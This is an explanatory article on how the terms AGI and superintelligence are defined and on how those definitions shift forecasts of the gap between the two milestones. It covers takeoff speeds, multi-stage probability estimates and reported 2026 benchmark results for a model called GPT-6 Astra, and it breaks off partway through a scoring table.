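# Would superintelligence follow quickly after artificial general intelligence? The evidence, and how definitions shape the forecasts

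## What narrow AI, general AI, strong AI and superintelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or superintelligence) is AI that is far better than humans at virtually all of them. Forecasters usually treat the two as successive milestones. They disagree about when AGI will arrive, or whether it already has, and about how long superintelligence would take to follow, with estimates ranging from months to decades. They disagree partly about facts, such as how much AI systems can speed up AI research, and partly about words, since two people who write "AGI" may mean quite different systems.

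### Narrow and general AI

A narrow AI system performs well in one field or a few and cannot apply that ability to others. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaFold, from the same company, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than any scientist can, but neither program can do the other's task.

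A narrow system can be extremely skilled. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Breadth and level of ability are separate dimensions, so a system can be high on one and low on the other. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), written for *Scientific American*, compares a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text), which were general but barely articulate. Philosophers have used other labels for the same contrast, such as Müller's (2020) distinction in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* between "technical AI", which automates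 particular tasks, and "general AI", the project of building a generally intelligent agent.

### Strong AI

"Strong AI" causes more confusion than any other term here because it has two unrelated meanings. In its original sense, introduced by the philosopher John Searle in 1980, it is the claim that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" and literally understands things. A more modest view is that the computer is a useful tool for studying the mind. Searle thought the stronger claim was false because, in his view, running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the program's answers are.

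Other writers later used "strong AI" to mean machines with general ability. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) complain that "strong" artificial intelligence lacks a precise definition of intelligence. Their concern is how to measure progress towards generally intelligent machines, whether or not such machines would understand anything in Searle's sense.

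A system could be AGI or strong AI without being both. A program that drafted contracts, proved theorems and diagnosed illnesses as well as skilled people do, but understood nothing, would count as AGI on nearly every definition in use and would not be strong AI. One of Searle's targets in 1980 was a set of programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about very short stories, for instance about a customer in a restaurant. Enthusiasts held that such a program literally understood the story. If they had been right, the program would have been strong AI in Searle's sense, even though it could only answer questions about simple stories.

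Forecasts of AGI are almost always forecasts of what systems will be able to do. The Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) deliberately leaves consciousness and understanding out of its definition. It notes that scientists have no agreed method for telling whether a machine has these attributes, so a definition that required them would be impossible to apply.

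### Where the term "AGI" came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about military technologies. In 2001 Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, came up with the same phrase, which became the title of a book Ben Goertzel was preparing (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). At first, a small group of researchers used the phrase to describe their unfashionable aim. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who even mentioned building machines that really think was considered "a nutcase".

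Those early descriptions combined several ideas. Gubrud described systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Goertzel's book emphasised self-understanding, autonomy and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built. Legg and Goertzel also popularised a simpler definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Most later definitions develop one of three ideas: matching people on cognitive tasks, doing useful work in their place, or learning new things as well as they do.

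### Matching people on cognitive tasks

The plain definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people, as Morris and colleagues observe. They address this with a grid that has two axes. Performance is how well a system does compared with humans, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that level. The examples below are theirs, from 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
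|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
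| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet; this cell is ASI |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on a few. A model that writes short essays like a competent adult but does most other things like an unskilled one is still an emerging AGI. The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Physical abilities add to a system's generality but aren't necessary for it, whereas the ability to learn new skills is. Morris and colleagues also judge systems by what they can do, whether or not anyone has deployed them, since laws and customs may delay the use of a capable system.

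They place other people's definitions on the grid and find them far apart. The computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the language models of the day were already AGI, had level 1 in mind. Legg's definition corresponds to level 2, and OpenAI's, which concerns the replacement of human labour, fits level 4.

Under the grid, a system should pass a very high percentage of the tasks in some future benchmark, though probably not all of them, but the grid specifies neither the percentage nor the benchmark. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports, that the generality axis has only two positions, narrow and general. They propose five, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. Another comparison of definitions, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), credits the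 grid with making generality explicit but criticizes the lack of a settled procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks. Those decisions therefore stay with the laboratory that created the grid.

The comparison group matters as much as the percentile. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Morris and Legg, propose testing systems on ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. Their human sample would represent all adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas the 2023 grid uses people who already have the relevant skill. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises a definition by Hendrycks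 and colleagues (2025), which compares machines with a "well-educated adult".

"Better than the median human" therefore has no fixed meaning. The median adult with a secondary education writes no software, so beating that person at programming is easy, while beating the median programmer is not. Definitions also differ in how they combine scores. A system with excellent reasoning and poor long-term memory might pass a test that requires competence on most tasks, but a profile of ten faculties would show a serious weakness. Burnell and colleagues expect such a system to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

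### Doing economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This sets a higher bar than Legg's definition, because the system has to outperform people rather than equal them, and it has to work on its own. The money people pay for work also gives the definition a natural yardstick. Morris and colleagues like that the definition does not depend on how the machine works inside, but they have three reservations. Some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as emotional insight, have no clear price. A system's economic value shows up only after someone deploys it. The wording also leaves open whether physical labour counts, though OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 suggests that the company did not intend it to.

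This definition came to have commercial consequences. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to its "pre-AGI technologies", but Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse if OpenAI reached AGI. The contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It repeats the charter's definition almost word for word, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Such a definition is hard to enforce because nobody can say on what day a system began to outperform humans at most valuable work.

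OpenAI and Microsoft tried to define AGI more firmly. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the changes. Under a 2023 agreement, which The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would reportedly reach AGI when it developed systems able to generate the maximum returns due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test is auditable, but it has little to do with general intelligence. A very profitable narrow product could pass it, while a brilliant general system would fail if OpenAI had no way to sell it at a profit.

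In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI.

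The arrangement lasted six months. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which it pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause is gone. With billions of dollars at stake, the two companies had tried a verbal definition, a profit figure and a panel of experts before settling on fixed dates.

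### Learning new skills, and intelligence as a continuum

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. He rejected judging intelligence by what a system can already do, arguing that a developer with unlimited training data can make a system skilled at any task. Suppose two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and become equally good at a new game, one after twenty hours of play and the other after ten million games. They would score the same on a skill test, but the first would be far more intelligent by Chollet's measure.

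The AI researcher Joscha Bach has a similar complaint about current models. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the entire internet, and would learn better from much less. Under definitions of this kind, a system that does most paid work better than people might not count as AGI if it needed far more data than a person would to learn that work.

Legg and Hutter had already tried to capture breadth and learning in a single number. They imagine an agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program, acting in an environment that gives it observations and rewards. Its intelligence is its expected success averaged over all the environments that a computer could in principle simulate, with simple environments counting for more:

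$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is one environment and E is the set of all environments. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, which is at most 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe has 1/1,024 of the weight.

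Deep Blue's V is very high for chess, but chess is only one of infinitely many environments, and the formula gives it a tiny weight because it is fairly complex. Deep Blue earns little reward in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats the action that brought the most reward. This learner plays chess very badly, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it picks up simple regularities in a great many environments.

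The weighting embodies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter defend it as what rational agents do anyway. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated rule fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In practice, one can only approximate the score, because no computer can calculate K in general.

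Its value here is conceptual. The weights sum to at most 1 and each V is at most 1, so every agent scores between 0 and 1. No point on that scale stands out as "human level" or "superintelligent". Goertzel makes the same observation without the mathematics: "The human level is an arbitrary point." People choose where to place AGI and superintelligence on a continuous scale, and the time between them depends on those choices.

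### Superintelligence

*Superintelligence* (2014), the book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that popularised the subject, defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. This definition excludes narrow systems such as AlphaFold, but it doesn't specify how far an intellect must exceed human performance. Bostrom distinguished three forms it could take: one that thinks like a human but much faster, one made up of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organisation, and one that is better in quality, roughly as human thought is better than that of other animals.

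Definitions since then differ mainly over whom the machine has to outperform. Morris and colleagues require it to outperform every individual human on a wide range of tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper again co-written by Legg and Hutter, requires an ASI to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Its example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than such a group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. For a group of 20,000, that is equivalent to 200,000 person-years of expert work in perhaps a year or less.

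The comparison with humans needs a fixed date, even if 2010 looks arbitrary. People become more capable as their tools improve, so the standard would otherwise rise every year. In the extreme case, humans could match any ASI by building one and giving it the task. Limiting the experts to 2010 technology and ten years of work rules this out. Genewein and colleagues considered a different test, under which a system is superintelligent once it performs equally well with and without help from a large group of humans. They set it aside because it might be even harder to meet, and because it encourages the mistaken idea that humans would have no role, when someone would still have to direct the system towards results that people want.

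They use "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is level 2 on the 2023 grid. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many things, since existing models already are. A system that equals human experts in every field but surpasses them in none would be well past AGI in their sense and well short of ASI, though they concede that one could arguably call it a form of superintelligence.

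Usage outside such papers is looser. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" today mean superintelligence. Under one sample definition in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), AGI arrives when an AI can "perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans". An AI that met that definition would already be almost superintelligent by the standard of the 2023 grid, so little progress would be left to make between AGI and superintelligence.

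### How fast is "quickly"?

Bostrom also supplied the usual terms for the speed of a takeoff. In his 2014 book, a takeoff begins when a machine reaches the general ability of an ordinary adult who has modern sources of information and tools. It ends when the machine's intelligence vastly exceeds that of all living people combined, a higher threshold than either of the DeepMind definitions. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

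The length of a takeoff is independent of its starting date. A forecaster can expect AGI in the 2060s and a takeoff of a few days after that, or hold that AGI is already here and superintelligence is forty years away. Bostrom drew the boundaries between takeoff speeds according to how much time people would have to respond. Decades would give governments time to pass laws and build new institutions, months or years would allow some response but probably only an improvised one, and days would leave hardly anyone time to deliberate. On this scale, a two-year step from AGI to superintelligence is a moderate takeoff, though most people would call it very quick.

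## How the choice of definition moves the date and the gap

The gap between AGI and superintelligence is the time between two dates, so it depends on how each term is defined. Suppose a forecaster expects a system that matches the median adult on most cognitive tasks in 2026, one that matches top experts on nearly all of them in 2032, and superintelligence in 2034. The gap is eight years if the first system counts as AGI but two years if only the second does, even though the forecaster expects the same systems on the same dates.

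If the date of superintelligence stays fixed, each year that a stronger definition of AGI adds to AGI's date shortens the gap by a year. In 2026, this forecaster could sincerely say both "AGI is here, but superintelligence is most of a decade away" and "AGI is six years off, and superintelligence will follow soon after", using a different definition of AGI for each, even though they sound like opposite views. Changing the definition of superintelligence moves the end of the gap. If a superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts, and that takes until 2037, both gaps grow by three years.

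The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra described this trade-off in real debates in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published in Planned Obsolescence. Cotra observed that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a milder version of it in mind, which inflates their estimate of the time from AGI to radical superintelligence.

Mixing definitions of AGI can even make the gap negative. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, for the date of a weak form of AGI. In late October 2025, the median answer was October 2027. The median forecast for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence was 32.8 months, which puts superintelligence in mid-2030. But the median date for a stronger form of AGI was June 2033, nearly three years after superintelligence.

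The odd result is partly statistical. Medians do not strictly add, especially when forecasts are as skewed as these (the range around 32.8 months ran from 9 to 135), and far fewer people had answered the question about superintelligence. Still, the order is possible, because the stronger criteria include robotics, and a system could surpass everyone at cognitive work before any robot had good manual dexterity.

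### Choices that move the date

The most familiar choice is which humans the system has to match. Benjamin Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that beating randomly selected people is not very interesting, because employers hire specialists for most jobs. But a definition that requires matching top experts takes AGI most of the way to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines superintelligence as a system whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. If AGI already means matching the best humans, it only has to gain that lead over them to become superintelligence.

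A definition of AGI that covers most tasks can also be met years before one that covers all tasks. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that AI abilities are too uneven for a system to meet all the usual definitions at about the same time. Suppose AI reaches human level on nine of ten abilities between 2024 and 2028, but on the tenth, learning on the job, only in 2036. A definition that requires nine abilities would be met in 2028, eight years before one that requires all ten.

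Physical work is often the slowest part. In January 2026, Cotra proposed in Planned Obsolescence a milestone that includes all of it, a "self-sufficient AI population" that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human died. It would need robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz, make chips and put up buildings. Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She expected many people who say AGI is already here to find this view crazy.

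A definition of AGI that limits cost can put its arrival later than the first capable system. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use an essay contest's definition of AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which they put at $25 an hour. Even a superhuman system would not count if it were too expensive, so superintelligence could again come before AGI. If the first capable system cost $2,500 for each hour of human-equivalent work, its cost would have to fall a hundredfold, which would take two years if it dropped tenfold a year and nearly seven if it halved each year. A limit on speed has a similar effect, since a capable system that needs a month to do a day's work may not be useful.

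Definitions also differ on whether to judge one system or many copies working together. Genewein and colleagues' test for superintelligence is based on 200,000 person-years of work by a group of human experts. Suppose an AGI equals a human expert but works ten times as fast. Then 20,000 copies would do 200,000 person-years of work in one year. If they coordinated as well as the human group, and if the work could be sped up this much, they would come close to passing the test without any copy being cleverer than a good expert. The gap between AGI and superintelligence might then depend mainly on how long a company needed to get enough chips.

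The last choice is whether to date AGI from when it first exists in a laboratory or from when it is widely used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, separates three dates: when a capability first exists, when people build it into widely used products or workflows, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months.

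Some definitions refer only to the last stage. The 2025 briefing *AGI*, from the AI evaluation group METR, includes one that requires world output to grow by 10% a year. In the AI Snake Oil essay *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even OpenAI's definition, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, describes the state of the world more than a property of a system. For example, they say, however capable an AI is, it cannot do a medical researcher's job unless people let it run large experiments on patients, and they argue that people should not and will not allow this.

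### Several conditions at once

Many definitions join several conditions with "and". Suppose AGI must match experts at cognitive work, cost no more than they do, control capable robots and be in wide use, and that AI has a 50% chance of meeting each condition by 2030. If the conditions are independent, the chance of meeting all four by then is

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.0625,$$

or about 6%. If they are fully correlated, so that whatever brings one brings the others, the chance stays at 50%. A more lenient forecaster, who accepts any one of the four as enough, would put the chance at 94% in the independent case.

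Requiring all four conditions also moves the median date. If the conditions are independent and equally likely, each needs about an 84% chance (the fourth root of 0.5) for there to be a 50% chance of meeting them all. If each condition reaches 84% only in 2042, the median date for AGI is 2042 instead of 2030, even though the forecasts for the individual conditions haven't changed.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made a real forecast of this kind. They multiplied ten probabilities for events by 2043, each conditional on the earlier ones:

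| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Mass production of chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |

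Multiplying the probabilities of the ten steps gives a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI. That figure is low in large part because of the definition. Running costs, robots and mass production are on the list because transformative AGI has to be cheap, able to do physical work and deployed at scale. Without those three steps, the other seven multiply to about 9%, more than twenty times as much. The comparison is rough because removing a step would also change some of the later conditional probabilities.

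Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls one misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 2% chance, but Trump won. According to the passage quoted in jefftk's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the main error is multiplying absolute probabilities instead of conditional ones. The probability for stage five should assume that the candidate has survived the first four, in which case he is probably stronger than he looked at the start.

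Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believe they avoided this error. They assume, for instance, that a world on course for transformative AGI would build chip factories far faster than today's world but also face a higher risk of war. The correlation between AI and the research behind the other steps is more difficult. An AI that could do research might help design cheaper chips and better robots, so success at the first step could raise the odds of several later ones. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected AI to help somewhat with robots but little with chips, whose energy efficiency is running into the limits of semiconductor physics.

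### Why ability at AI research matters more than the label

The gap depends mainly on when AI systems start to substantially speed up AI research, which may come before or after AGI. A system that equals the median adult on most tasks might contribute nothing to AI research, since the median adult can't do it. A system could also be excellent at AI research but poor at law, teaching or physical work. Todd thinks AI that automates AI research could well come before AI that can do most other jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that an intelligence explosion is near, agree that AGI and recursive self-improvement could each exist without the other.

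Another invented example shows how this affects the gap. One unit is the progress that AI developers make in a year without AI's help. At the start of 2027, weak AGI is two units away, AI that can take over AI research is four, strong AGI is ten and superintelligence is twelve. In the second row of the table, progress becomes four times as fast once AI takes over the research.

| | Weak AGI | AI takes over research | Strong AGI | Superintelligence | Gap from weak AGI | Gap from strong AGI |
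|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 2029 | 2031 | 2037 | 2039 | 10 years | 2 years |
| Fourfold acceleration | 2029 | 2031 | mid-2032 | 2033 | 4 years | 6 months |

Acceleration shortens both gaps. But a forecaster who uses the strong definition and expects no acceleration reports a gap of two years, while one who uses the weak definition and expects a fourfold acceleration reports a gap of four years. Someone comparing only the gaps would conclude that the first forecaster expected faster progress. A short gap is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster expects rapid self-improvement, unless one also knows how demanding their definition of AGI is.

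There are signs that AI progress has begun to accelerate before AI meets the broader definitions. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically did, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. It forecasts separately when an AI could replace a company's human researchers and when more general systems will arrive. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also separates the two, and lists six events that people's "timelines" may refer to, including a system with particular capabilities, an effect in the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

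### Is AGI too vague to forecast?

If a date can move this far with the definition, there may be nothing definite to forecast. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that AGI has no precise meaning and does not refer to any particular imminent technology. They say its definitions vary in ways that mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it, or the beliefs of fringe ideologies. Their examples include OpenAI and Microsoft's $100 billion profit test and Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's admission that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition".

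A vague definition does less harm when AGI is far off, however, because the general direction can be clear even when the exact target is not. The first invented forecaster's date for AGI is 2026 or 2032, depending on the definition. In 1996 those dates were 30 and 36 years away, and either would have told a listener roughly what to expect. In 2026 the same six-year gap is the difference between AGI arriving now and arriving sometime in the next decade.

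Toner compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud and concludes that the word has outlived its usefulness. Today's best systems are inside the cloud because they meet some definitions and fall well short of others. One person may use "AGI" for a chatbot with tools, while another means an AI that could run civilisation without humans. Toner thinks "superintelligence" is still far enough from existing systems to indicate a direction. If so, the start of the gap between AGI and superintelligence is now harder to identify than its end.

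Hanna and Bender's objection is strongest against forecasts that never define their target. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without a definition, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could score that prediction. Lee contrasts it with the forecasting panel LEAP, which defines its target as AI that beats the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. People may dispute LEAP's thresholds and the motives behind them, but they can still argue about when AI will meet those thresholds.

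Forecasting sites need precise conditions that someone can check, but these narrow the target, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the sites' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. An agreed definition would not end the dispute either. They find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

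## Tests of existing systems: is general intelligence still theoretical?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". If they are right, the period between AGI and superintelligence has already begun, and forecasters only need to predict how long it will last.

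The AGI Society, a research association, said in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web, in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), reported that Brockman did give a definition, OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" Without answers to those questions, nobody could check a model against the phrase.

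Huang also had a commercial interest in the claim. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. As The Next Web says, this doesn't make him wrong. TechSpot reports that he had made a similar claim in March about an earlier generation of AI agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less definite. Shortly before the launch, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

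### Astra and the proposed tests

There is no generally accepted test for AGI, so the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the many tests researchers have proposed. The oldest is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The Lovelace Test requires a program to create something its designers cannot explain from how they built the program. For both tests, the AGI Society cites evidence from earlier GPT models, not from Astra. Researchers still disagree about whether those models passed the imitation game, partly because they disagree about whether the experiments followed Turing's instructions.

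Other proposed tests require a physical body. In the "coffee test", a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a cup of coffee. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* says the test is often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Astra is software, so it could not attempt this test without a robot.

Most of the direct evidence comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks for a text-only command line. OpenAI's examples, listed in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), ranged from laying out a circuit board to drafting a tax return. These examples show considerable breadth, but the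 AGI Society found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

It also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems, since a claim that Astra is AGI has to rest on what Astra can do. Within days of the launch, OpenAI released a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it.

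### Learning unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

The best evidence for Astra's generality comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests how well a system learns something new. The ARC Prize foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, built it from simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to win. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the benchmark, the best AI models scored below 1%, according to Semafor, and Chollet said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI.

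Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It got the lower score in the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The other set-up uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories. Astra scored 96.7% in this set-up even at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with 35.2% in the standard one.

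The higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who remember their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize publishes both scores. The standard set-up allows different companies' models to be compared on equal terms, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions too.

With its reasoning preserved, Astra also took fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human figures come from ARC Prize's tests of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could finish the games, because an AI might need far more trial and error.

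This is a strong result under Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. But the move count covers only the experience a player gains within a game, not the vast amount of text and other data used to train the model. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

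### Ten tasks and a bet

Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus had already made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, about how many of ten tasks AI could do by the end of 2027. Under the terms in their December 2024 article, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if AI can do fewer than eight, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it can do eight or more. Both men agreed that eight or more would be strong evidence of generality.

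| Level of ability | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write accurate, engaging short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
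| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level discoveries; turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The rules allow some tailoring to each task, but not ten separate systems. A panel of judges will decide whether AI could do each task at a reasonable cost. Marcus and Brundage suggest about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort.

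When Astra came out, Marcus wrote in a post, quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks as far as he knew. The news digest *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release* reports that Marcus credited Astra with one or two after Huang's announcement. Two of the tasks do look close to being achieved. ARC-AGI-3 is much like the video-game task, though its games are simpler than most commercial ones. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof resembles the mathematical task, but Marcus and Brundage later suggested that this task require success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

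Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. Only six of the ten tasks are at or below expert level, so a system that completes eight must complete at least two at the limit of human ability. Hardly any human could pass. A definition of AGI this demanding leaves only a short gap before superintelligence.

### A score out of 100

Marcus also helped write a less demanding definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which has more than thirty authors, describes an AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The list has ten domains, each worth ten points, and a score of 100% means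 AGI.

| Domain | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning, inferring what others know | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing a short list | 2 | 4 |
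| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without making them up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Describing images, mentally rotating shapes | 0 | 4 |
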